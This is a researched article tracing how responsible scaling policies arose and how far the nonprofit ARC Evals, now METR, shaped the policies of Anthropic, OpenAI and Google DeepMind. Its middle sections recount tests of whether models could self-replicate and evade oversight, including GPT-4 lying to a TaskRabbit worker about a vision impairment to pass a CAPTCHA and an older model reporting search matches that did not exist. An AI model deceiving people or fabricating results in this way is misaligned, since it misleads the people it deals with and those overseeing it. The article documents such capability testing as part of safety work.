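# Responsible scaling policies: how far a nonprofit's idea shaped the safety policies of frontier AI companies

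## The concept, the nonprofit and the question of influence

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company that develops advanced AI states which dangerous abilities it can handle safely with its present safeguards, and when it would have to stop until those safeguards improve. The name came into public use in September 2023, when the AI company Anthropic published a policy under that title. A week later ARC Evals, a small research group in Berkeley, California, published a general proposal for such policies. ARC Evals has since become an independent nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). According to METR's *Updates*, Amazon, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had also published such policies by February 2025.

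The nonprofit METR takes some of the credit, saying on its website that it prototyped a way for developers to scale their safeguards with the measured abilities of their models, and that many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea. Its influence could have been strong, if companies did something they would never have done otherwise, or weak, if they adopted a convenient version of a step they were about to take.

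Each company has its own title for the document, so Painter (2025) used the neutral name "frontier safety policy" in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk he gave as METR's policy director. Such a policy rests on if-then commitments, which are promises that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or will not proceed.

### What ARC Evals proposed

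The definition comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a post published on 26 September 2023, while the group was still ARC Evals. Under this definition, an RSP specifies "what level of AI capabilities an AI developer is prepared to handle ..." with its current protective measures, and the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep deploying AI systems or scaling up their capabilities. "Scaling" here includes better prompting, new tools and fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) as well as larger models, since any of these can give a system new abilities.

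ARC Evals thought that a good policy should have five components:

- Limits: the specific observations about dangerous capabilities that would indicate that further scaling is unsafe, or strongly might be.
- Protections: the aspects of the developer's current safeguards that are necessary to contain catastrophic risks.
- Evaluation: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- Response: whether the developer is prepared to pause if a model goes past the limits and protections cannot improve quickly, and to treat any dangerous model with enough caution in the meantime.
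- Accountability: how the developer makes sure that it keeps its commitments, how others can verify this and criticise the policy, and how it avoids rushed or opaque changes to the text.

The response component constrains a company most. Without it, a company could set limits, run tests and publish the results, and still do as it liked. A pause commitment, a promise to stop training or deployment when safeguards fall behind capabilities, limits that freedom.

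Biological weapons were the group's first worked example. Someone with enough expertise in biology could probably already build a dangerous weapon. ARC Evals feared that a future language model would give that expertise to people who lack it by walking them through laboratory protocols in detail. A developer with an RSP would therefore commit to testing its systems for this ability.

Painter describes the typical threshold as a model that can guide an unsophisticated novice through developing a biological weapon. Companies often ask him whether the available tests measure an increase in risk beyond what the same novice could do with an ordinary search engine. A warning result is therefore evidence that novices get substantially further with the model than without it. ARC Evals did not quantify "substantially", so a developer has to define it when it writes down its limits.

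The warning also has to come early enough to act on. Beth Barnes, the founder of ARC Evals, described one way to arrange this in an interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (Filan, 2024). Testers make the task easier, for instance by giving hints or breaking it into parts, and treat the gap between success on the easier task and success on the real one as a safety buffer.

Once a model has strong capabilities in this area, the developer needs two safeguards. For deployment, it must make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, can get the model to help with a weapon. It can restrict usage, monitor users, or train the model to refuse, but whatever it chooses has to work very reliably. For security, it must be confident that no malicious actor could steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained system. Painter explained that refusals alone are not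 enough because a thief who has the weights can train the refusals away.

The consequences depend on which safeguard is missing. If a developer cannot prevent users from misusing the model, it must not deploy it, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and avoid developing further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. With both safeguards in place, the company may continue deploying the model, which ARC Evals expected would probably be very useful in medical research.

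ARC Evals offered all of this as an illustrative best guess. For far more extreme abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, it suggested that a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely. It also described a provision that might let a company continue despite the risk if rivals were pressing ahead.

The proposal was meant to appeal to people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. People who expect a catastrophe would get a halt if tests found dangerous abilities, and people who think the worry is premature would not have to accept one before then. But this compromise depends on accurate tests, and ARC Evals admitted that the science was very new. Barnes worried that evaluators would ask a model a question once, make no proper effort to draw out its abilities, and conclude that it was harmless. By 2025 Painter thought it was getting harder to show convincingly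 that a model *cannot* do something, because models were catching up with the hardest tasks testers could devise.

### From ARC Evals to METR

ARC Evals began as a project inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*. ARC works on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. Barnes ran the evaluations project and reported to Christiano, whom ARC Evals later credited with much of the intellectual content and design of RSPs. She had previously worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, according to METR's *Beth Barnes*. Both were among the companies her group would later try to persuade.

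The group first became known for testing AI models. In March 2023 Barnes published an account of its work with OpenAI and Anthropic to test whether GPT-4 and Claude could gain resources and evade human oversight without help. ARC Evals later used the term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) for a model's closely related ability to acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. A system with this ability might spread across the internet like a computer worm and become impractical to shut down.

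Barnes described the laborious method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. Her team considered the easiest way a model might take over, then tried to isolate the hardest steps. They gave the model a task, such as using a credit card to set up a server running a copy of itself, and watched how it failed. Then they supplied a missing tool or corrected a recurring mistake to see whether the model would then succeed. GPT-4 had no good way to browse the internet, so a person acted as its browser, following its instructions on where to click.

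In one trial, GPT-4 used a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get past a CAPTCHA, and told the worker it had a vision impairment. It was less competent at phishing. It could identify the steps of a campaign, but would send the email before building the website the email linked to. The models managed several of the necessary components but could not combine them reliably. Barnes called the testing insufficient for many reasons. The team had not been able to fine-tune GPT-4, which might have revealed more capabilities.

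ARC Evals specialised in dangerous-capability evaluations, which matter to the policies because an if-then commitment needs a test of whether its condition has been met. Painter described his policy team's job as working out what these evaluations should be *used* for. The nonprofit therefore had a practical reason to promote RSPs, and relevant expertise to offer companies that wanted to write one. Its interest in the outcome is also a reason for some caution about its own account of its success.

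On 19 September 2023 ARC Evals announced that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December it became METR. Donations fund it, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It has no formal authority over the companies and has never had the power to block a release. When Filan asked Barnes in 2024 about METR's relationship with the companies, she said it tries to have good opinions about what should happen and takes opportunities to advise, nudge and prototype. She estimated that policy work made up about a tenth of METR's activity, with Painter doing most of it.

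### Three company policies

The three best-known policies are those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, with numbered tiers of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework, under which it grades a model's risk in several categories and makes deployment and further development depend on the grades. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and defined "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose severe risks unless the company adds protections.

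### Four questions about influence

In late 2023, ARC Evals was already listing its achievements in a job advertisement, *Generalist Software Engineer, Web Dev and ML focus*. It said that Anthropic had credited it for the company's RSP, that several leading companies were building evaluation teams inspired by its work, and that, thanks to its efforts, people now took it for granted that developers should test for autonomous replication. Job advertisements present employers favorably, but the bigger problem is that these claims are about different things, and one could be true while the others are false. It therefore helps to separate four questions.

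The most ambitious claim is that the policies exist because of the nonprofit. A company's acknowledgement does not establish this, because people also thank those who helped with work they would have done anyway.

ARC Evals may have led companies to adopt policies sooner than they otherwise would have. In its September 2023 post, it said it was realistic to hope that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. When models improve quickly, an earlier policy can matter a good deal, even if a similar one would have appeared a year later.

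One question is whether ARC Evals changed what the policies said. A company might have written a safety policy without any prompting and still have included autonomous replication as a threat because ARC Evals had defined it and built tests for it. Comparing the texts can help show such influence, although two groups that worry about the same dangers may arrive at similar wording separately.

Painter says he has seen the policies change companies' conduct. In his experience, a company that writes down which safeguards it will need becomes more willing to hire for security and safety, because its leaders realise that this work could one day delay their next model. He has advised many of the companies, so he is well placed to notice such changes, but he gave no figures. Even if he is right, crediting the nonprofit would require evidence that it was responsible for the policies, or for the parts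 of them that made the difference.

All four questions ask for a comparison with something that nobody observed. Suppose that a woman has to catch a train at 7.30. Her brother telephones at 6.40 and wakes her, and she catches it. She had also set her alarm for 6.45. The call certainly woke her, yet without it she would have caught the same train. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the person or organisation in question, and in the brother's case it amounts to five minutes of sleep. Her catching the train is an example of overdetermination: the call and the alarm were each enough, so removing one would not have changed the outcome. (Philosophers often call it preemption when one cause gets in ahead of another that stood ready. The distinction does not affect the measure of influence used here.)

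AI companies might have adopted responsible scaling policies even without ARC Evals, because in 2023 governments were asking them for safety commitments and they employed safety researchers of their own. If either of these would have led to much the same policies within a few months, ARC Evals made little difference to whether the policies exist, though it may still have affected their date and wording.

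The presence of other pressures does not show that the nonprofit's part was unimportant. A result is overdetermined only if a second cause would have been enough to produce it, and that has to be shown for the particular result in question. For example, a government that wanted some kind of safety pledge might have accepted a promise to test models and never asked for a threshold that would trigger a pause.

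ARC Evals' influence may also vary from company to company. Anthropic wrote its policy before there was any other to copy. Many later companies wrote theirs after signing the commitments that governments and developers agreed at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Any influence ARC Evals had on them may have been indirect, through the summit text and the policies other companies had already published.

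## What was proposed before September 2023, and by whom

Most of the ideas in Anthropic's policy were already in print when the company wrote it. The four most relevant here are tests, thresholds, matched safeguards and a commitment to pause. Various people had proposed one or more of these since 2022, and the dates of their proposals rule out some claims about who borrowed from whom.

### The first tests

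Most of the evidence for where the tests began is people's recollections. In a later online discussion, a former OpenAI employee recalled being on the OpenAI team that came up with dangerous-capability evaluations in 2022. The employee thought the idea came mostly from Barnes and Jade Leung, who were both on the team that spring, and believed that all three leading companies started such work that summer. Another participant first heard the proposal from Leung and a colleague in April 2022 and found it new, but could not remember any team publicly known to be doing the work in August, when Barnes was recruiting for hers.

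Such memories can be wrong. The former employee also suggested that the idea might have come from Anthropic, through a researcher who had recently moved there, then corrected this because the researcher had joined only around the end of the year. Both people were talking about tests, and neither recalled anyone at OpenAI proposing that a bad result should oblige a company to stop.

Beth Barnes started her project at ARC in about June 2022. By late July she was recruiting contractors at $50 an hour through her post *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (2022). The contractors would play the part of the outside world, as in a text-based game, while a language model tried to earn money and copy itself. They would also look for steps that a model would need to complete to gain power and that were very hard for current models, even with clever prompting.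 Then they would debate whether a model could find a way around those steps.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) soon explained the purpose of its tests in a job posting. It hoped to create measures on which companies could base commitments. For example, a developer whose model hit "capability threshold X" would commit not to train a larger one until it had hit "alignment threshold Y". ARC wanted a similar condition for deployment, and it described testing companies' models before release as "a warm-up to stronger commitments in the future". The posting was edited in December 2022, but ARC also gave the same example in an EA Forum hiring thread for May to September, so the idea was probably public by the end of that summer.

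This is the earliest if-then commitment in the public documents considered here, and in outline it has all four parts. But X and Y were left undefined. ARC did not yet know what level of ability should count as too dangerous, or how to measure alignment well enough to tell whether a model had reached the required level. Alignment was also the only safeguard in the example. A year later, ARC Evals put much more weight on preventing misuse and the theft of model weights, so its idea had changed a good deal by the time it published the full proposal.

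### Plans and promises in early 2023

Barnes (2023) described a more definite threshold, autonomous replication, in *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, a talk at EA Global, a conference for people interested in effective altruism. Testers could give a model extra training to bring the ability out. The talk apparently came before the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, since she treated an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, as one of the most capable available to the public. That model was far from reaching this threshold. When her team asked it to improve the program it was running on, it searched a file, found nothing, and wrote a summary of matches that did not exist.

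Barnes wanted developers to agree to put sufficient protections in place if a model reached such a threshold. She thought they might accept because a developer that did not expect the danger soon would give up little by making a conditional promise. The agreement would also ease the pressure to take risks, since each developer would know that the others had accepted the same limit. She planned to write good standards before governments became heavily involved, have "some friendly labs" sign up, and then ask policymakers to make the standards mandatory.

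The talk is strong evidence that Barnes was trying to get companies to make such promises before any had done so. But her threshold did not cover biological weapons. She acknowledged that a model might help someone build one without being able to act on its own, and said that other researchers were thinking more about such dangers. Bioweapons later became a standard threshold in company policies, but that idea may not have come from her team.

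OpenAI also made proposals in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Bashir (2023), in *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet*, dates to 24 February. (By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, OpenAI meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans.) The company called for independent audits before developers release new systems. It thought that developers might at some point need an independent review before training a system, and that the most advanced of them might have to limit how fast they increased their computing power. It also wanted public standards for when to stop a training run or withdraw a model from use. But OpenAI did not set thresholds, match safeguards to them, or promise to stop in any particular circumstances.

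A later OpenAI post, *Governance of superintelligence*, did include a threshold of capability or computing power. Developers above it would answer to an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would inspect their systems and require audits. This is a proposal for regulation, which a company could support without restricting itself in the meantime.

Anthropic came closer on 8 March, when it announced in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it would soon promise publicly not to develop models "beyond a certain capability threshold" unless it could meet safety standards. It also planned to let an independent organisation evaluate its models' capabilities and safety. The announcement included tests, a threshold, a safety condition and an implied pause, six months before Anthropic published a policy. Like ARC's example, it did not specify the threshold or the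 standards.

The plan came at the end of a passage about a dilemma. Anthropic believed it could do useful safety research only on the most powerful models, but building them might speed up the arrival of dangerous ones. A promise to continue building such models only under certain conditions is a natural response, so Anthropic had a reason to want one regardless of what ARC advised.

A week or so later, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document on the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. OpenAI wrote in it that ARC had been given early access to several versions to test. Mezha.Media reported at the time that ARC did not have the final version. That version could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better, and both improvements were relevant to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions. ARC's reassuring result therefore applied to models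 somewhat less capable than the one the public received. This exercise supplied only one of the four parts, the test. OpenAI had published no rule for what it would do if ARC found that GPT-4 could replicate.

### A joint paper and a White House pledge

In May, 21 researchers from companies, universities and nonprofits published *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023), a much fuller account of how testing might guide a developer's decisions. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, the acquisition of weapons, and self-proliferation, which is much the same as autonomous replication. They proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm were it misused or misaligned. To release such a model, a developer would need very strong controls on misuse and very strong evidence that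 the model would behave as intended.

Shevlane and colleagues also wanted the tests to affect training. Developers should look for warning signs in smaller models before a large training run, and test again at regular intervals during it. If the results were worrying enough, they should delay or pause the run. They could then study the problem, change their training methods, or train a weaker model, which the paper calls "careful scaling". The paper also advises developers to have other projects ready for the idle computers, and to avoid firm promises to customers or investors about when a particular model will be released.

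The paper does not specify how worrying a result must be before a developer has to pause. It mentions thresholds mainly in suggesting that developers could tell one another when a model passes one, with the thresholds set high enough to reveal little to competitors. Shevlane and colleagues advised companies to write internal policies for running tests and responding to the results, but did not match particular safeguards to particular levels of ability. No company made a commitment by contributing to the paper.

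Four months before the first company policy, people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had co-written the paper, which recommended tests, pauses and policies. Ten of its authors worked at Google DeepMind, Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo were at OpenAI, Jack Clark was at Anthropic, and Christiano was at ARC. The acknowledgements include Barnes. Groups other than ARC were also building tests. To measure manipulation, Google DeepMind had a game in which a model had to lead an unsuspecting person to say a particular word. OpenAI and its outside testers had examined GPT-4's cybersecurity skills and its ability to buy certain chemicals.

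This makes it hard to argue that ARC Evals alone was developing the idea. But Christiano helped write the paper, and it describes ARC Evals' work on self-proliferation as an early example of the tests it proposes, so it does not show that the companies would have reached the same point without ARC.

On 21 July the White House announced voluntary commitments by Anthropic and other leading companies. In its September post, METR, then called ARC Evals, noted that several companies had agreed to test their systems for self-replication. The commitments also covered basic security for model weights. They set no capability threshold and contained no promise to pause. Anthropic (2023) said its later policy overlapped with the commitments mostly in its measures for existing models, which it did not think posed a risk of catastrophe. The policy added much stricter requirements for more dangerous models.

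ARC Evals gave the self-replication pledge as its example when it claimed, in its job advertisement, to have made such testing normal. The claim is plausible for this one test. The pledge cannot support a larger claim about responsible scaling policies, because a company could test for self-replication, find it, and continue without breaking the pledge.

### Two publications a week apart

Anthropic published its policy on 19 September 2023, and ARC Evals (now METR) published its general proposal on 26 September. By then the phrase "responsible scaling" had already reached politicians. ARC Evals said in its post that it had been "consulting with several parties" about the policies, and in a footnote to that remark it cited discussions of responsible scaling in a California state senator's press release, an Anthropic blog post, and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British Secretary of State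 for Science, Innovation and Technology.

ARC Evals edited the post a month later, but the paragraph it marked as changed was about regulation, so the footnote is probably original. The footnote suggests that the group had spread the idea privately before publishing a definition. The minister and the senator may have learned the phrase from ARC Evals, but they could also have heard it from Anthropic or from each other's advisers.

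The following table compares the main proposals and events.

| Date | Source or event | Tests | Threshold | Matched safeguard | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably by September 2022 | Alignment Research Center, job posting | Planned | "X", with no value | Alignment, with no value | Proposed |
| Early 2023 | Barnes, talk | Under way | Autonomous replication | "Sufficient" protections | Implied |
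| 24 February 2023 | OpenAI, plan for AGI | Independent audits | None | None | Standards for stopping |
| 8 March 2023 | Anthropic, core views | Outside evaluation planned | Unspecified | Unspecified safety standards | Planned |
| March 2023 | ARC's test of GPT-4 | Done | None | None | None |
| May 2023 | Shevlane and colleagues | Described in detail | For reporting only | General controls | Recommended |
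| July 2023 | White House commitments | Promised | None | Basic security only | None |
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic, policy | Promised | Set for the next level of risk | Set for the next level of risk | Promised |
| 26 September 2023 | METR, proposal | Recommended | Illustrative | Illustrative | Recommended |

### What the dates can settle

ARC Evals published its post on 26 September, a week after Anthropic's policy, so the post cannot be the source of that policy. ARC had described a conditional commitment in a job posting before Anthropic's March statement, so ARC Evals cannot have first learned of the idea from that statement or from the policy. The joint paper and the White House commitments came after both the job posting and the March statement.

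Anthropic wrote that its commitments followed the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were still developing. ARC Evals had evidently shared its work before publishing it, so the September publication dates, a week apart, don't show who had the idea first.

The date of ARC and Anthropic's first serious conversation about such a policy would be more useful, but neither has published it. If they talked before Anthropic announced its plan on 8 March 2023, the announcement itself may have resulted from ARC's advice. If they talked only afterwards, ARC's influence was much smaller, because Anthropic had already decided to make commitments of this kind and ARC Evals helped it work out the details.

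There are some hints that ARC and Anthropic talked early. ARC tested Claude as well as GPT-4 before its wider release, according to Shevlane and colleagues, so they were in contact at around the right time. ARC also saw this sort of testing as preparation for stronger commitments, which gave it a reason to raise the subject. But a company can let outsiders test a model without discussing when it would stop building new ones. Barnes said in early 2023 that her team could not share much of its work publicly, so the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that no such talks happened.

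It is also possible that ARC and Anthropic had the same idea independently. Testing a product and restricting it if it proves dangerous is normal in other industries. Barnes mentioned nuclear energy and gene editing as precedents, Shevlane and colleagues mentioned drugs and airliners, and Anthropic borrowed its levels from biological laboratories. People who knew how such rules worked could have come up with the idea of a capability threshold on their own.

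The test for autonomous replication is less likely to have several independent origins, because it has no obvious counterpart in those industries. Barnes's contractors were working on it in 2022. OpenAI then invited ARC to run it on GPT-4, Shevlane and colleagues credited ARC Evals with building evaluations for it, and companies promised the White House they would test for it. Because the order of events matches the credit others gave, this is the best evidence from this period that ARC Evals influenced what companies did, although it concerns one kind of test and not the policies as a whole.

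Barnes and Christiano had both worked at OpenAI, as had Anthropic's founders, who led the training of GPT-3 there. An idea that began among colleagues at OpenAI could have reached ARC and Anthropic separately, making their proposals similar even if neither influenced the other. The two organizations also had a personal tie through Holden Karnofsky, who advised Barnes's project in 2022 and later helped ARC Evals with the framing and language of RSPs. He is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders.

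OpenAI's 2018 Charter contains an older conditional promise to help other organisations advance safety instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development. OpenAI reminded readers of this clause in February 2023. A rival's progress would trigger the promise, whereas a responsible scaling policy depends on what a developer's own model can do. Still, former OpenAI employees would have been familiar with the idea of a company committing in advance to stop competing.

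The discussions of spring 2022 are a less likely common source for ARC and Anthropic, because by then Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI and were training the first version of Claude. If they learned of the proposal for dangerous-capability tests, it must have been through some later contact, possibly with Barnes herself. Leung, however, took part in the discussions and was still at OpenAI when she co-wrote the May 2023 paper, so OpenAI could have developed its later policy from ideas that its own staff had been discussing since before Barnes's project began.

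## What the participants say about where the idea came from

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described the origin of responsible scaling policies several times, not always in the same way. In November 2023 he attributed the idea to the Alignment Research Center (ARC). A year later he recalled working it out in conversation with Paul Christiano, ARC's founder. ARC's account has also changed slightly, but both organisations agree that Christiano was central.

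### Anthropic's acknowledgments in 2023

In version 1.0 of its policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". It named two models for its commitments, the framework that Christiano and ARC Evals were developing and the proposals on responsible AI then emerging from governments in the UK, the EU and the US, so the acknowledgment is also evidence of government influence.

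Anthropic was more generous in its announcement of the policy. It recognised ARC Evals' leadership in "originating and spearheading" the ARC framework, which it said had "inspired our approach". "Inspired" is a causal claim, since it means that Anthropic knew the framework and drew on it. The first phrase, taken literally, credits ARC Evals only with originating its own framework, which nobody disputes.

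Anthropic gave its most specific credit for its tests of autonomous replication, which it said it had developed in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals. Under its policy, a model that succeeded on half of a list of replication tasks would need the stricter safeguards of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). For biological weapons, Anthropic said it was working with biosecurity experts and did not mention ARC Evals. It also singled out ARC Evals' help with tests of autonomous capabilities in the announcement.

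This part of the acknowledgment deserves more weight than the general praise because polite thanks are usually vague, and here Anthropic identified a particular contribution and credited other people with a different one. It also fits ARC Evals' earlier work on such tests.

Anthropic credited the nonprofit most plainly six weeks after publishing its policy, when Amodei spoke to government representatives at the AI Safety Summit in Britain. Amodei (2023), in *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, described responsible scaling policies as "initially suggested by the Alignment Research Center".

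In the same speech, Amodei said he had spent 10 to 20% of his time on the policy for three months, writing several drafts from scratch, and had devised and proposed the ASL system. He said one of his co-founders had spent half their time on it over the same period. Together, that is about two months of full-time work for one person. Amodei was advising other companies to involve their executives, so he had a reason to emphasise his own part, but the figures make it unlikely that Anthropic simply adopted a text from ARC Evals.

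The two claims are compatible, because ARC could have suggested that companies write such policies and Amodei could have designed the levels that Anthropic used in its policy. If the three months ended with publication, he began drafting in about June 2023. Anthropic had said in March that it would make commitments of this kind, so the drafting is little evidence of why it decided to have a policy.

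### A conversation in late 2022

No known document from the time dates ARC and Anthropic's first discussion of such a policy, but an Anthropic co-founder later recalled that he and Christiano first talked about it in late 2022. He said this in *Building Anthropic*, a recorded conversation among the co-founders that the company released in December 2024, when another co-founder asked whose idea the RSP was and suggested "you and Paul". The speaker was almost certainly Amodei, since one of the others soon listed "Dario and Paul" among the people behind the big ideas.

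As he remembers it, they began with a single cap. A developer would stop scaling at a particular point until it knew how to solve certain safety problems. But it seemed strange to have only one point where a company would impose a cap and then lift it, so they turned to a series of thresholds. At each one, the developer would test whether its model had the relevant capability, and would have to adopt stronger safety and security measures as capabilities grew.

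The single cap closely resembles the example in ARC's job posting, which was probably public before the conversation Amodei describes. If Amodei remembers correctly, Christiano's organisation already had the conditional promise, and the series of thresholds emerged when the two men talked. This would also fit Amodei's claim to have devised the ASL system, which is a series of thresholds. But the posting gave only an example, and Christiano may already have had several thresholds in mind.

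Amodei says the general design was left to a third party because other companies would be less likely to adopt the idea if it came from one company. He says Christiano "went off and designed it", many features changed, and Anthropic worked separately on how the policy should operate.

This makes the acknowledgments of 2023 harder to interpret. People tend to believe a statement that goes against the speaker's interest, because the speaker has little reason to invent it. Anthropic appears to make such a statement when it credits a nonprofit with an idea that it could have claimed. But at the summit Amodei was urging other companies to write policies of their own, and if he thought that rivals would more readily copy a neutral group's proposal, crediting ARC also helped Anthropic. In that case, his statement about ARC may still be true, but it went against Anthropic's interest less than it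 appears to.

By December 2024 this motive was weaker, because many companies had already published or promised similar policies. Anthropic also had more to gain from presenting itself as the source of a successful idea, especially in a recording about its own history. Amodei still said that Christiano had designed the framework, and that concession is more convincing than the one he made at the summit.

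His memory is not reliable on every point. He says Anthropic announced its policy within a month or two after Christiano announced the concept, but Anthropic published a week before ARC Evals did. He may have been thinking of the months when ARC Evals was privately consulting companies and others about the idea, or he may have reversed the order. He was speaking 15 months after these publications and about two years after the conversation with Christiano, so he could also have the date of that conversation wrong.

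Christiano could have influenced Anthropic's March 2023 announcement only if he and Amodei talked before it, so an error of a few months in Amodei's date would matter. ARC's early tests of Claude give that date some support. But Amodei does not say which of them raised the subject, so confirming the date would not establish whose idea it was.

### Who "came up with" it

In other recent statements, Amodei and Anthropic have given the company more of the credit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Dario Amodei Anthropic CEO on Claude AGI the Future of AI Humanity* (2024), Amodei described the policy as a solution that "we came up with" in collaboration with METR and Christiano. This wording makes Anthropic the main author and the others collaborators, whereas the account a year earlier was that ARC had suggested the idea. The phrase is weak evidence because it comes from a long, unscripted interview,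 and Amodei did still name METR and Christiano.

When Anthropic introduced the third version of its responsible scaling policy (RSP) in February 2026, it called the RSP "our attempt to solve the problem" of risks that do not exist when a company writes its policy but could emerge quickly. At the summit, Amodei had described much the same problem. He had presented RSPs in general as an attempt to deal with it, and had credited ARC for them. The later wording is less generous to ARC, but Anthropic wrote its own policy and can fairly call it "our attempt" without claiming to have invented the category.

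Amodei told the summit that Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish an RSP, which is true. He had just credited ARC with suggesting the idea, but someone who heard only that Anthropic was first might reasonably conclude that it had invented RSPs.

### The nonprofit's account

In its September 2023 post, ARC Evals (now METR) gave Christiano most of the credit for the design and thanked Holden Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with "framing and language". It also said it was indebted to many people who had worked on similar ideas. This was a concession, since an organisation promoting a new proposal would normally prefer to look original. The acknowledgments did not name Anthropic, although by Amodei's account the company had been working on the idea at the same time.

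Painter gave a different account in his 2025 talk. He said that in early 2023 METR first worked out how to describe what it was asking of companies, with "some input from advisors", including Christiano. ARC Evals had credited Christiano with much of the design. "Advisor" is also an odd description of his position in early 2023, when ARC Evals was still part of his organisation.

There is an innocent explanation, because Painter was talking about how the group described its request to companies, which is close to the "framing and language" for which the original post had thanked him and Karnofsky. If he meant only this, Christiano could have supplied most of the substance while others worked out how to present it. Painter also made the remark in passing during a talk about something else. He added that many people had since built on the ideas, and that each company had put forward its own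 vision of how such a policy should work.

His date roughly matches Amodei's. If Amodei and Christiano discussed the idea in late 2022, the nonprofit could have turned it into a request to companies in early 2023. Around that time, Barnes was looking for developers who would sign up to such standards.

METR says on its website that it prototyped the approach. This claim is modest and probably true, since an organisation can prototype something using other people's ideas. METR also makes the stronger claim that many developers have since adopted policies "built on this idea". This concerns why other organisations acted as they did, and METR's word is not enough to establish it.

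METR also has an interest in making the claim, since a charity that has changed how the largest AI companies operate is more attractive to donors than one that has only tested their models. It refuses money from AI companies and donations from employees of the leading ones. These rules help protect its judgement of the companies' models, but they do not remove the temptation to overstate its own achievements.

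### Personal and financial ties

These participants had known one another for years. When Open Philanthropy, a large philanthropic funder, explained in March 2017 why it had recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, it disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, its executive director (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now his wife and the president of Anthropic.

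Open Philanthropy also supported ARC, recommending a grant of $265,000 and then, in November 2022, one of $1.25 million over two years. It said the second grant was for general support and described ARC's work as research on aligning AI with human interests. That grant was made around the time of Amodei's conversation with Christiano, but nothing in its stated purpose connects it with safety policies for companies. It does show that ARC depended partly on a funder that Karnofsky helped to lead.

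Karnofsky then worked with ARC Evals in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. About a year after Anthropic adopted its policy, he began spending much of his time advising the company on it, and in January 2025 he joined Anthropic full-time with the policy as his main responsibility. He has a financial interest in the company through his wife. In September 2023 Anthropic named Christiano as one of the five initial trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, to which its board is ultimately accountable. Amodei described the trustees as having no financial stake in the company.

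Anthropic and ARC Evals agree about Christiano's role, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had been rivals. Their staff had discussed the idea together, so they could have made the same mistake, and each organisation had reasons to speak well of the other. Anthropic gained the approval of an outside group with expertise in dangerous capabilities, and ARC Evals gained a company that had put its proposal into practice.

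Anthropic's leaders more likely saw an advantage in the nonprofit's independence than invented its project. Amodei's remark about preferring a third party gives some support to the suspicion that the proposal was Anthropic's and that a nonprofit presented it to make it look neutral. But ARC had probably published its own example of a conditional commitment before he and Christiano talked, and Barnes was soon seeking agreement from several developers, as one would expect of someone pursuing her own plan.

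The ties also make it more likely that ARC influenced Anthropic. A chief executive is more likely to take advice about when to stop building his company's main product from an old colleague and housemate than from a charity he barely knows. But the ties make it difficult to decide how much of this influence belongs to the nonprofit. If Christiano had taken a university post in 2021 instead of founding ARC, he would still have known Amodei, and they might still have had the same conversation. But Barnes's team might not have existed to build the tests, and ARC could not have offered the proposal to Anthropic's competitors.

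The participants mostly discuss Christiano personally when they describe the design, and ARC Evals when they describe the tests. None of these accounts is Christiano's own. His would be especially useful because he took part in the conversation with Amodei and ran the organisation that published the proposal.

### Inspiration and necessity

None of these statements implies that Anthropic would have had no policy without ARC Evals. ARC Evals could have inspired the policy even if Anthropic had already decided to write one.

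In his speech, Amodei gave a reason to have a policy whether or not anyone had suggested one. He said that the computing power available for AI was growing eightfold each year, which made general progress predictable, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would acquire a particular dangerous skill. He asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car might spontaneously acquire a dangerous power, such as the ability to fire a rocket boost. A company that saw its products this way would need to test them often and decide in advance how to respond.

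Amodei might have reached that conclusion without Christiano. But he gave this explanation after the policy existed, and people often explain a decision by the reasons that seem best to them afterwards. His explanation shows that he understood and accepted the argument by November 2023, but not that he would have thought of it, or acted on it so soon, if nobody had proposed it to him.

The testimony makes it fairly likely that Christiano discussed the idea with Amodei before Anthropic announced its plans. The evidence is stronger that ARC Evals advised Anthropic while it was writing the policy and helped develop its tests for autonomous replication, because Anthropic acknowledged this help at the time and described it.

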